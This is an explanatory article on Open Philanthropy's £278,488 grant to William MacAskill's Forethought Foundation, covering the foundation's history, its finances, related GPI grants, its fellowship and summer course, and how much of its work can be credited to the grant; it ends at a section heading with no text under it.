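# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research

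## What was the Forethought Foundation, and who paid for it?

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has one recorded grant to the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research under that name. The grant was for £278,488 (about $348,993), and a copy of Open Philanthropy's grants database dates it to April 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, the money was to support the foundation's promotion of academic research on global priorities.

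The Forethought Foundation was an Oxford project that the philosopher William MacAskill set up to pay for research on how to do the most good, especially over the very long term. It ran from 2018 to 2024, always as part of a larger charity. MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others most. His website lists three non-profits that he co-founded: Giving What We Can (2009), whose members pledge part of their income to charity; 80,000 Hours (2011), which gives careers advice; and the Centre for Effective Altruism (2012), which housed the foundation.

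### Global priorities research and longtermism

Global priorities research is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible. A charity evaluator might compare two malaria programmes by lives saved per pound. Global priorities researchers study the more basic questions behind such comparisons, including how much the interests of people who do not exist yet should count, and whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a small benefit that is certain.

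Some made-up numbers illustrate the last one. A donor can either save one life for sure or pay for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the higher expected value, which here is the number of lives saved multiplied by the probability of saving them. The sure option has an expected value of 1 and the gamble has an expected value of 1,000, so the gamble is the better choice under this rule, even though a donor who takes it will almost certainly save nobody. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain where the rule goes wrong. Perhaps we may ignore probabilities below some threshold, or perhaps there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, but both changes create other problems.

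The puzzle matters a good deal for longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, but the chance that any one project changes its course is usually small. EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), which explains several grants including an early one to Forethought, gives a stronger definition of longtermism as the idea that the value of what we do today depends primarily on its effects in the very distant future. Someone who accepts the first definition could still put a lot of money into malaria nets for the sake of people alive now, but that is harder to defend under the second.

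The foundation did not require its researchers to be longtermists. MacAskill wanted it to support work that criticised longtermism, work that defended it, and studies of what it would imply for present decisions.

### How Open Philanthropy made grants

Open Philanthropy investigated possible grants and recommended the ones it favored. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for most of them. This is why Good Ventures' *Forethought Foundation* also lists the £278,488 grant, in nearly the same wording, as one that Open Philanthropy recommended.

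The procedure is clearer in an earlier and much larger grant. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded $3,112,969 to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford University research centre for philosophers and economists. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* names Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator and notes that he and the institute's staff reviewed the page before publication. Open Philanthropy was therefore already funding this kind of research ten months before MacAskill announced Forethought, and the GPI grant was almost nine times what it later gave the foundation by name.

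Open Philanthropy also kept a public database showing each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The listed recipient could be a project or research centre that was not a separate legal entity, such as GPI.

Open Philanthropy has changed its name several times. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, traces it to a partnership that Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell began in late 2011. The partnership started as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" around December 2019. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

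### The plan of December 2018

MacAskill announced the foundation on 4 December 2018. He had developed it with Laura Pomarius at the Centre for Effective Altruism to complement GPI, which ran programmes for researchers in Oxford. Forethought would pursue the same mission with academics elsewhere, first in economics and philosophy and later, they hoped, across the humanities and social sciences.

Its four staff were MacAskill, the director; Pomarius, the assistant director; and two research fellows, Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics. They planned to offer graduate students a fellowship with a stipend of £5,000 a year, make some larger research grants, and give GPI practical help, such as looking after its visitors and saving its staff time.

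The budget for 2019 and 2020 together came to between £1.12 million and £1.47 million:

| Item | Planned spending, 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | £300,000 |
| Programmes (fellowships, small research grants, PhD scholarships and the like) | £650,000 to £1 million |
| Office, travel, software, training and similar costs | £170,000 |

The foundation aimed to raise £1.5 million and had raised £450,000 by the time of the announcement. This budget did not include the larger research grants, which MacAskill expected to recommend directly to major donors.

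Forethought's starting date is a bit uncertain. According to MacAskill's website, he founded it in 2016, while the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021) lists him as Forethought's director from October 2017. The project probably existed inside the centre for a year or two before it had a public programme.

### Legal status

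MacAskill and Pomarius aimed to turn Forethought into an independent British charity in 2019, but this never happened. The accounts for the year to June 2021 still list it as one of the centre's projects, alongside 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. MacAskill and Pomarius were both on the charity's senior management team. MacAskill was also a trustee, so he sat on the board that oversaw his own project.

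"Centre for Effective Altruism" was the name of both a legal charity and one of the projects inside it. The charity renamed itself Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022 and added "(UK)" the following February, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). The project kept the old name. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, lists both names under a single charity number. There is also an American sister charity. Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status* uses "Effective Ventures" as an umbrella term for the two charities, which worked together to sponsor projects and run their operations.

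In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) decided to turn all of the charity's projects into separate organisations. Forethought was still part of the charity the following summer, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). It left on 28 February 2025, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), and by then its staff were studying the transition to superintelligent AI. The trustees described Forethought as one continuing project, whereas *Forethought Foundation*, an EA Forum wiki entry, states that the foundation closed in 2024 and treats the AI organisation, Forethought Research, as a different body.

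Whichever account is better, the foundation was not a separate legal entity when Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2023. Effective Ventures must have received the money on its behalf, probably through its British charity, since the grant was in pounds.

### Where the money came from

MacAskill did not name the donors behind the first £450,000. Members of the public could give through EA Funds, an online platform that collects donations and makes grants. One of the platform's own funds, the EA Meta Fund (now the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund), was also an early backer. On 8 March 2019 it paid Forethought $64,000 as part of a $512,000 round of grants to ten recipients.

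The fund argued mostly for the value of academic work. Its managers thought that papers in leading journals convey complicated arguments more faithfully than talks or blog posts, last longer, and can influence later academics who cite them. They admitted that the process was slow and expensive, with perhaps only a few papers a year reaching the top journals, but judged the possible gains worth it. They deliberately left risks and reservations out of the published summary, so it gives only the favourable side of their reasoning.

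The fund's managers (Ding, Foster and colleagues, 2019) reposted the explanation on the EA Forum after the Centre for Effective Altruism finished its due diligence. The centre was checking a grant to one of its own projects, from a fund whose money it held. That is not improper in itself, but it makes the $64,000 weaker evidence of outside confidence in Forethought than a grant from an unconnected foundation would have been.

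EA Funds put Forethought's remaining funding gap for 2019 and 2020 at £400,000 to £800,000, depending on how many programmes it ran. If the December budget still applied, the foundation had raised roughly £700,000 by March. The Meta Fund's contribution, about £49,000 at the exchange rate of the time, would have covered roughly 6% to 12% of the gap.

After that the best evidence is in the charity's audited accounts, which have a separate fund for Forethought:

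| Year to 30 June | Income | Transfers in or out | Spending | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £1,615,961 | none | £536,298 | £1,538,923 |
| 2021 | £1,552 | −£146,090 | £625,011 | £769,374 |
| 2022 | £1,094,295 | none | about £1,964,000 | −£100,741 |
| 2023 | £1,542,469 | £1,316,240 | £1,733,458 | £1,024,511 |
| 2024 | −£147,720 | none | £599,532 | £277,259 |

Income in the year to June 2020 exceeded the entire £1.5 million fundraising target, and it also covered spending in the next year, when almost nothing came in. Spending over those two years was about £1.16 million, at the low end of the original plan, though the comparison is rough because the plan used calendar years. Around £540,000 of this seems to have gone out as grants. Spending then tripled in the year to June 2022. The negative income for 2024 presumably means that the charity reversed or moved out more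 than it took in for Forethought. Several other projects have negative figures for the same year.

In 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism, by then a project alongside Forethought, transferred £1,316,240 to Forethought in Britain. This was not a gift, because an equal amount moved the opposite way between funds of the American charity. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) explained that the exchange let Forethought operate for longer in Britain. This means Forethought also had money in the United States, so the British accounts may omit some of its income and spending.

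The charity did not break its donors down by project, but it did report how much it received from Open Philanthropy in total, because one of its trustees, Claire Zabel, was a program director there. In the year to June 2023 it received £39,037,949, or 63% of its income. The trustees acknowledged that Zabel had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's decisions about several of the charity's projects, but did not say which projects. This shows that funder and recipient were close, but not that Zabel decided the Forethought grant. Zabel remained on the charity's board until March 2024.

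The charity received so much money from Open Philanthropy that some of Forethought's other income could easily have come from there without a grant page naming Forethought, but it could also have come from elsewhere. The charity named individual donors as its other main source of income that year. It also received £2,766,546 from the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and earned £119,614 in royalties from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which Forethought promoted. None of these sums can be matched to the Forethought fund.

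The £278,488 equals about 16% of what Forethought spent through the British charity in the year to June 2023, and about 5% of what it spent there over the five years in the table. If we count only the named grant, Open Philanthropy was a substantial donor for one year and a fairly small one over the foundation's life, but its real share may have been considerably larger.

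## What did Open Philanthropy give, and what reasons did it publish?

Open Philanthropy's only public explanation for the £278,488 grant was two sentences long. The first gave the amount and the purpose, which was to support Forethought's promotion of academic research on how to improve the world as much as possible, "especially across the long-run future". The second placed the grant within Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy explained what global priorities research is, but not why it wanted more of this research in 2023 or why Forethought was a good place to fund it.

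Neither sentence has a date. The April 2023 date comes from a copy of the grants database, and the exchange rate is weak evidence for it. Open Philanthropy converted £278,488 to $348,993, or about $1.25 to the pound. That was roughly the rate that month, but the pound was also near that level at other times in 2022 and 2023.

The explanation also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the grant. Open Philanthropy did not say who investigated the grant, what period it covered or what it would pay for. It published no forecast of what the foundation would achieve with the money and no follow-up on what happened.

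Forethought's whole mission was to promote research on global priorities, so a grant for that purpose could presumably cover salaries and events as well as payments to researchers. But £278,488 is such an exact figure that it may have come from an unpublished itemised budget, in which case Forethought may have had less freedom in how it spent the money.

This was the only grant to Forethought under its own name.

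### Which programme the grant belonged to

Open Philanthropy had two focus areas with nearly the same name, "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The capacity building programme, formerly called effective altruism community growth, helps people who want to work on preventing catastrophes that could endanger billions. Open Philanthropy described its main job as finding and supporting people who are, or might become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees".

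The grant probably belonged to the general category, although a foundation that paid graduate students to study global priorities would have fitted the description of capacity building quite well. Open Philanthropy wrote that the grant "falls within" its work on global catastrophic risks. It used the same wording for its 2022 and 2023 grants to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which it filed under "Global Catastrophic Risks". For capacity building grants, it tended to write about growing a community of people, which it did not do for Forethought.

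Open Philanthropy did not separate the two categories very strictly, so the Forethought grant's label does not matter much. In early 2023 it made two small grants through Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises donors, to support individual philosophers. It filed $47,500 for Richard Chappell under capacity building and $74,557 for Kacper Kowalczyk's research under the general heading.

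Good Ventures sorts the grants differently again. Its *Grants Database* lists a $110,000 grant for university scholarships under "Effective Giving and Careers", while Open Philanthropy filed the same grant under capacity building. Totals by category therefore differ between the two databases.

### How large it was

The 2018 budget works out at £560,000 to £735,000 a year, so the grant would have covered 38% to 50% of one year as MacAskill first planned it. By 2023 the foundation was spending much more, and the grant equalled only about 16% of its British spending in the year to June. But the grant came in April, the tenth month of that financial year, so much of it probably paid for work in the following year. British spending fell to £599,532 that year, and the grant equals 46% of that.

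It was a modest grant for Open Philanthropy. The April 2023 entries in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* include $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation for fellowships and research on emerging technology, and $5 million to the National Science Foundation for research on safe machine learning. Others were much smaller, such as $49,000 to the American University of Beirut for a diagnostic test.

### The grants to the Global Priorities Institute

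GPI is the natural comparison, because MacAskill set up Forethought to complement it. Open Philanthropy's support for the institute has six entries in its database:

| Date | Amount | In pounds | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | £2,410,953 | five years | general support |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | not given | not given | general support |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | £2,391,333 | four years | general support |
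| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | £2,005,206 | two years | general support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | £2,065,000 | not given | operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | £2,395,000 | not given | operational costs |

These entries total $17,626,434, about fifty times the Forethought grant. In 2023 alone, GPI received $5,584,752, sixteen times the Forethought grant. The first entry is more than Open Philanthropy committed in February 2018, because the total in its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* includes an August 2019 supplement. The last entry combines two grants.

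The grant periods overlapped. When Open Philanthropy made the four-year grant in 2021, the original five-year grant still had about two years to run. It added a two-year grant in August 2022 and another grant six months later. GPI could therefore expect Open Philanthropy to keep funding it, and could hire on that basis. Forethought had no such series of grants in its own name, though its parent charity received a great deal of funding from Open Philanthropy.

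In February 2023, Open Philanthropy sent a grant to GPI through Effective Ventures, the charity that housed Forethought. It sent the October money through both Effective Ventures and Oxford University. Earlier grants had gone through the university or through Americans for Oxford, which collects American donations for it. Some of the money Effective Ventures received for global priorities research in 2023 was therefore for GPI, and it would be a mistake to credit all of it to Forethought.

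### The case Open Philanthropy made for GPI

Open Philanthropy wrote somewhat more about GPI, and that writing is the closest thing to a published argument for funding global priorities research. But it is evidence only about GPI, since Forethought worked with academics outside Oxford and whoever approved its grant may have had quite different reasons.

Open Philanthropy's basic argument was that GPI does foundational research that can inform people and institutions trying to do as much good as possible. If a few large donors are about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, a paper that changes where they spend it could be worth far more than it cost. Open Philanthropy also wrote that GPI intended to use the first grant to hire three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics and two operations staff, move to a larger office, host visiting researchers and hold seminars. Someone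 could check five years later whether GPI had done these things, which is impossible for the Forethought grant.

The argument works only if the research reaches people who control money, changes what they do, and would not have happened anyway. In its public descriptions of the GPI grants, Open Philanthropy gave no evidence for these conditions and did not compare GPI with other ways of spending the same $3 million. It may have done both in private.

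The stated purpose of the support also changed over time. In 2018 Open Philanthropy put GPI under its interest in supporting effective altruism. Good Ventures' published description of the 2021 grant gives the aim as "growing the community of people doing research on humanity's long-run future". From 2022 Open Philanthropy placed the grants within its work on global catastrophic risks, where it also put Forethought the next year. GPI's work did not obviously change as much as these labels did. Open Philanthropy may just have reorganised its programmes.

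One reason for a programme about catastrophes to fund moral philosophy is that a disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. If those generations matter as much as we do, preventing such a disaster is worth vastly more than the lives it would save today. Whether they matter that much is the sort of question GPI and Forethought existed to study. Open Philanthropy said that "scope-sensitive giving", meaning giving that takes the number of people affected seriously, often leads to a focus on global catastrophic risks. It did not spell out this connection for either organisation, and such research could also weaken the case for the programme that paid for it.

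Of the three purposes Open Philanthropy gave for supporting GPI, growing the community of researchers seems to fit Forethought best, because the foundation planned to involve more academics in this kind of work.

### Money for Effective Ventures and for MacAskill's book

Open Philanthropy made several other grants around the same time that went near the foundation but not to it.

Two of them paid for copies of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $75,617 to the American charity Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Support for What We Owe The Future* reproduces the funder's explanation that this was to reimburse student organisers who bought the book for reading groups and club events. Open Philanthropy made a separate reimbursement grant to the British charity "at the same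 time", although Good Ventures lists that grant as $37,128 and dates it to January.

Together the two grants total $112,745, enough for about 5,600 copies at $20 each. The money helped MacAskill's ideas reach students, which was also one of Forethought's aims, but it did not fund Forethought's research programmes. Effective Ventures may have received a little of it as royalties on the book.

The general support totalled $14,175,000, about forty times the Forethought grant. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $11,425,000 to Effective Ventures Foundation, a figure it updated in March 2023, and $2,750,000 to the American charity, a grant that Good Ventures dates to February 2023. Open Philanthropy said all this money was meant to grow the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

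General support is money a charity can spend however it thinks best within its mission. Effective Ventures could have passed some to Forethought, or spent it on the shared legal, financial and administrative work that Forethought relied on. The second seems quite likely, since Effective Ventures existed to run its projects' operations. But there is no documented transfer of this money to Forethought, so adding any of it to the £278,488 would be guesswork.

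Open Philanthropy's money could also have reached Forethought indirectly through EA Funds, a donation platform. In February 2023 Good Ventures gave EA Funds $3,150,000 for its Long-Term Future Fund and Infrastructure Fund to grant to others. The Infrastructure Fund had backed Forethought in 2019 under its old name and could in principle have done so again with this money, but there is no record that it did.

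### After the collapse of FTX

The grant came about five months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded many effective altruism projects.

By early 2023, organisations like Forethought faced more competition for less money. Bergal (2023) reported in April that the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its funding bar, the standard an application must meet, at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects focused on the long-term future. Applications to the fund also rose, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023.

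Open Philanthropy did not mention FTX in its explanation of the grant. The grant may have replaced money that Forethought had lost, but it could equally have been under discussion before November 2022 or have had nothing to do with FTX. It is also unclear whether any of the FTX Foundation's donations to Effective Ventures had been meant for Forethought.

### The funder's seat on the charity's board

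Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy program director, was still a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity when Open Philanthropy made the grant. This is a conflict of interest, because a trustee has a duty to act in the charity's interest and a grantmaker has to be willing to turn it down. Trustees may also find it hard to disagree with a colleague whose employer supplies 63% of the charity's income.

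A charity might accept this because a trustee from a major funder knows the field and can see how the charity is run, which may help both sides. Fairly few people also understood this kind of work well enough to oversee it.

The safeguard on record is that the charity disclosed Zabel's position in its published accounts. Disclosure lets outsiders notice a conflict of interest, but only recusal would have kept Zabel out of decisions about Forethought. Open Philanthropy did not state who took part in the decision in its two sentences on the grant.

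Naming the investigator would have helped here. Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the investigator of GPI's 2018 and 2021 grants, so readers could check his connections to the institute. The sum in Forethought's case was small, less than 1% of the £39 million that the British charity received from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2023. The overlap matters much more for the general support, because the amounts were larger and the charity had more freedom over how to spend them.

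## What did the foundation's programmes do, and how much can be credited to the grant?

Forethought's main programme was the Global Priorities Fellowship, which gave graduate students a small stipend and put them in touch with researchers in Oxford. The foundation also offered doctoral funding, sponsored a summer course in economics and supported MacAskill's work on *What We Owe the Future*. Most of this happened before Open Philanthropy made its grant in April 2023, so little of it can be credited to the grant.

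### How the fellowship worked

Forethought advertised the fellowship on a philosophy jobs site in November 2018, about two weeks before MacAskill announced the foundation. According to the Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellowship*, full-time master's and PhD students in any country could apply, even without experience in the field. The foundation expected mainly economists and philosophers to apply. Applications closed on 27 December, and payments were due to begin the following September.

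A fellow received £5,000 for the first year and could then apply for extensions until the end of the degree. Forethought encouraged fellows to spend the money on research costs such as conference fees or a computer. It also planned a yearly workshop in Oxford, at its own expense, where fellows could get advice from senior researchers, and it offered them sessions with a productivity coach. Only fellows could apply for full PhD funding, which required a separate application, and Forethought told them they would have a good chance of getting it.

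The stipend of £5,000 a year was too little to live on, so it alone probably didn't decide whether someone did a doctorate. It was more likely to affect what they wrote about and whom they met. Forethought suggested some topics, including how bad human extinction would be and whether maximising expected value is still the right rule when the probabilities are tiny.

The terms had changed somewhat by 2022. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which by then handled applications jointly with Forethought, described a one-year stipend that fellows could renew for a second year. Postdocs could join but got no stipend. GPI's list of benefits no longer included full PhD funding.

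Two of the foundation's lists of fellows give an idea of the programme's size. Forethought's *Global Priorities Fellows* names 14 fellows from 2019 who returned for 2020, so the first cohort may have been larger. A later list with the same title, the Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows*, names 37 for 2022. Sorting them by their own descriptions gives roughly this:

| List | Economics and policy | Philosophy | Other subjects | Total |
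|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 fellows returning in 2020 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| 2022 cohort | 19 | 15 | 3 | 37 |

The three "other" fellows studied politics, psychology and law.

Some of the 2022 fellows worked on the field's central questions. Dylan Balfour studied how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value, and Karri Heikkinen studied longtermism and population ethics. Others worked on much less closely related topics. Gah-Kai Leung studied the ethics of managing earthquake and tsunami risk, and Urte Laukaityte studied the philosophy of psychiatry. Forethought had asked for newcomers, so this variety was partly intended, but it means that not all 37 fellows were doing global priorities research.

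### The merger in 2023

GPI's own Early Career Conference Programme brought PhD students, postdocs and junior faculty to Oxford for four weeks in June to work on a project under supervision. In 2022 it shared an application process with Forethought's fellowship, and everyone GPI accepted became a Forethought fellow unless they opted out.

The two organisations merged their programmes the next year into the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. The first round ran from 12 June to 7 July 2023, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*. Each fellow worked with a supervisor on a proposal for a new research project and presented it at a closing workshop. Fellows who finished the project could present it at GPI's workshop the following June, where there was a prize for the best paper.

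Student fellows in 2023 had to spend a month in Oxford, whereas in 2022 they could take the stipend and attend only a short event. The longer visit was probably more useful to those who could attend, but it was somewhat at odds with MacAskill's original plan to support academics who were not in Oxford.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) supplied the supervision, and Forethought's part seems to have shrunk to paying the £5,000 stipends. The evidence that it paid them is slightly indirect. The 2023 announcement offered the stipend without naming who would pay it. GPI later named Forethought as the source, but for a round planned for 2025, and it marked the payment "to be confirmed".

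### Doctoral funding and the Oxford scholarships

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) awarded two Oxford scholarships for global priorities research that are easy to mistake for Forethought's doctoral funding. The Atkinson Scholarship supported doctoral students in economics, with GPI paying for the first two years and Oxford's economics department paying for the remaining one to three. GPI's *The Parfit Scholarship* describes the philosophy version, which covered fees and provided at least £19,000 a year in living costs for three years. GPI awarded at most two scholarships a year across both schemes from 2019 to 2023, so there were no more than ten. GPI did not mention Forethought in its descriptions of them.

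There seems to be no public count of the doctorates that Forethought itself funded, though its accounts suggest there were some. The foundation appears to have given out around £540,000 in grants over the two years to June 2021. That would have paid for 108 stipends of £5,000, or an average of 54 a year, well above the 37 fellows of 2022. Some of the money therefore probably went on larger awards, most likely full PhD funding, though small research grants to other academics could also explain the total.

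### The summer course

There is better evidence about the summer course than about the fellowship, because the course's teacher published the feedback. Philip Trammell, one of Forethought's first staff members and a 2019 fellow, taught the two-week course in Oxford on economic theory for people who want to do the most good. Forethought sponsored it, and GPI helped with operations.

The first course ran from 20 August to 2 September 2022. Trammell (2022) reported in *ETGP 2022* that 179 people applied, 46 were accepted and 34 attended at least part of it. Sixteen of the 34 were doing an economics doctorate or about to start one. Most of the rest were research assistants, undergraduates or master's students, and one was an assistant professor.

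The opening weekend covered philosophical and mathematical background. The first week was on macroeconomics and the second on microeconomics, with two 90-minute lectures each weekday and accompanying exercises. Topics included economic growth under AI, game theory for AI governance, and quadratic funding, a way of matching donations that favours projects with many small donors.

Twenty-four people answered the feedback survey. All were at least weakly satisfied, although two would not have recommended the course to people with similar skills and interests. One later explained that the course had mostly been an overview of results, with little on methods or current research. Eighteen respondents thought the course might have changed their research plans, and six of those were sure or almost sure that it had. The subjects that had become more attractive to them included growth theory and explicitly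 longtermist research.

Six is a quarter of the people who answered and 18% of those who attended. That is a pretty good result for a two-week course, but Trammell collected the answers within weeks, and plans made at the end of an enjoyable summer course don't always last through the next year of a PhD.

Trammell concluded that more people should organise structured courses instead of the usual reading groups and summer research fellowships. But errors had made some of the 2022 exercises impossible to solve, and most people soon stopped trying them and socialised in the evenings. For 2023, Trammell planned easier exercises, slightly fewer slides per lecture and a 15-minute break in the middle. Trammell also wanted to advertise the course more clearly as graduate-level, because the 2022 lectures had turned out harder than applicants might have expected. Only five attendees were women, and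 the small number of women and non-white people put some respondents off, so Trammell planned to look for applicants more widely. A second lecture on AI and growth would replace the one on quadratic funding.

The course ran again in 2023 but not in 2024, according to Forethought's *Topics in Economic Theory & Global Prioritization*.

### The foundation's own research

Forethought also had its own research agenda. Forethought's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risk* lists open questions, including how to divide money between correlated extinction risks.

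The benefit of eliminating one risk depends on how it is correlated with others. Suppose two possible disasters each have a 10% chance of killing everyone this century. If they are independent, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving both, and eliminating one raises this to 90%. If they can never happen together, eliminating one raises the chance from 80% to 90%. If they always happen together, the chance is already 90%, and eliminating one achieves nothing because the other still kills everyone. A donor who looked only at the 10% figures would value eliminating one disaster equally in all three cases.

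Trammell himself studied a different question, whether philanthropists could influence the future through trusts that grow for hundreds of years before paying out. At a 5% real return, £1,000 becomes about £131,500 after a century. The case for waiting depends on whether the trust would last that long, whether its managers would keep to its purpose, and whether giving opportunities would get worse more slowly than the money grew.

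The largest project was MacAskill's book, *What We Owe the Future*. It argues that future people matter morally, that there could be a vast number of them, and that we can improve their prospects, perhaps by preventing extinction or changing the values civilisation ends up with. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported significant progress on the manuscript in the year to June 2021. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) lists finishing, publishing and marketing the book among Forethought's objectives for the next year, along with grants and mentorship for fellows.

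Forethought's stated mission widened at the same time. In the 2021 report it was to promote academic work, but a year later it was to promote and communicate both academic and non-academic work, and to present effective altruism and longtermism in social and traditional media. Forethought's British spending tripled in the year to June 2022, and the book was probably one reason. The American charity also paid for some of the marketing. The trustees judged that the book sold well and spread its message effectively, but they included no sales figures or other evidence in their review of the year.

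### What some of the fellows did later

Two of the 2019 fellows wrote papers on the puzzle about tiny probabilities. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should sometimes prefer a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit to a smaller benefit that is certain, because the theories that avoid this have consequences that are even harder to accept. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that the opposite approach, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, does not defeat longtermism. Both papers are the kind of work Forethought wanted to encourage. But Wilkinson was already working on longtermism when he was a fellow, and Kosonen on decision theory and population ethics.

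Basil Halperin, a 2022 fellow, is a more interesting case, because Halperin's listed interests were monetary economics, long-run growth and theory. In January 2023 Halperin and two co-authors posted *AGI and the EMH* on the EA Forum. *AGI and the EMH* argued that people who expect AI to make them very rich soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect either. At the time, rates were not high. The post applied standard macroeconomics to a question few macroeconomists were asking. The fellowship may have helped Halperin do this, although an economist interested in growth could also have done so without it.

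Other fellows moved further into the same network. Owen Clifton spent June 2022 at GPI working on what we owe future generations if consequences are not all that matters. Clifton was one of only a couple of former fellows GPI invited back for the summer term of 2023, according to Queen's University in Canada. David Rhys Bernard, whose doctoral interests included long-term forecasting, went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities and later became a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, according to Bernard's EA Forum profile. Global priorities research can affect where money goes through fellows who later work for large grantmakers.

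Trammell kept working with MacAskill, and in 2025 they wrote *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. Forethought (2025) describes the paper as setting out a formal way to compare work on humanity's survival with work on how well it flourishes. By then Forethought was concentrating on AI.

### What the grant could have paid for

The grant was made in April 2023, so it cannot have contributed to the 2019 to 2022 fellowships, the first summer course, *What We Owe the Future* or Halperin's post. It could most easily have supported the 2023 fellowship and the second summer course. Fellowship applications had closed on 15 January, so the grant could have helped pay the fellows but did not affect who applied.

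The £278,488 grant would have covered at most 55 stipends of £5,000 if Forethought had spent it on nothing else. Stipends for a cohort the size of the 2022 one would have cost £185,000, about two-thirds of the grant, or £180,000 without Ross Pain, who was a postdoc and so fell outside the stipend rules. Full doctoral funding on the Parfit Scholarship's terms costs at least £57,000 per student for living expenses alone, so the grant would have covered at most four students, and fewer once fees were included.

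These are upper limits, since Open Philanthropy did not mention stipends in its explanation of the grant.

Some of the grant may have covered earlier spending. Forethought's fund had a deficit of £100,741 in June 2022, and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported that a later grant had cleared it, without naming the donor. The report mentions a resignation in July 2023, so the trustees finished it after Open Philanthropy made its grant, which could be the one they meant. If so, about 36% of Open Philanthropy's grant went towards the deficit. But Forethought had £1.54 million of income that year, and it seems at least as likely that a bigger grant from another donor cleared the deficit.

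Another problem is that Forethought might have done the same things without the grant. Its British fund held £1,024,511 at the end of June 2023. If the full £278,488 had arrived by then, the fund would have held £746,023 without it, still more than the £599,532 it spent over the following year. By June 2024 the balance would have been almost zero instead of £277,259. Forethought could therefore have paid for everything it did through the British charity up to that point without Open Philanthropy's grant.

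In practice, Forethought would probably have been more careful, because the charity's policy in 2021 was to keep at least six months of operating costs in reserve. A lower balance might have led Forethought to cut a programme or delay a hire. The grant may have mattered mostly by making it safe to go ahead with plans that other donors had already paid for.

The joint fellowship is even harder to credit to one grant, because Open Philanthropy was also helping to pay GPI's operational costs. If a 2023 fellow later wrote an important paper, it could be credited to the supervision and the month in Oxford as much as to the stipend.

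### Why the fellows' careers are weak evidence

Forethought set out to choose promising students, who tend to do well anyway. Many of its fellows were already at universities such as MIT, Harvard and Princeton. Several were also involved in effective altruism before they joined. Among the 2019 fellows, Maximilian Negele had been an intern at Giving What We Can, Kosonen was on the committee of the Oxford effective altruism group, and Signe Savén was on the board of the Swedish one. If fellows later did global priorities research, Forethought may just have been good at spotting people who were already going to do it.

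Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would help. If the rejected applicants went into the field nearly as often, the fellowship probably made little difference. A large gap would be harder to interpret, since the fellows were presumably stronger or keener from the start. Comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out would be better, because those groups should be much more alike.

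The samples are small for this comparison, though. Suppose 15 of 37 fellows ended up in the field, compared with 11 of 37 similar applicants who did not get a place. The gap would be 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce it. Forethought would have needed to combine several cohorts to detect anything but a very large effect.

People who were accepted to the summer course but missed it because of a clash of dates would make a fairer control group than the rejected applicants, since such a clash has little to do with talent or commitment. Twelve of the 46 people accepted in 2022 did not come, and Trammell mentioned that several of them had clashes with the start of term or with pre-PhD mathematics classes. That is only a few people, and Forethought does not seem to have published any follow-up of either group.

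## What happened to the foundation and its funding after the grant?

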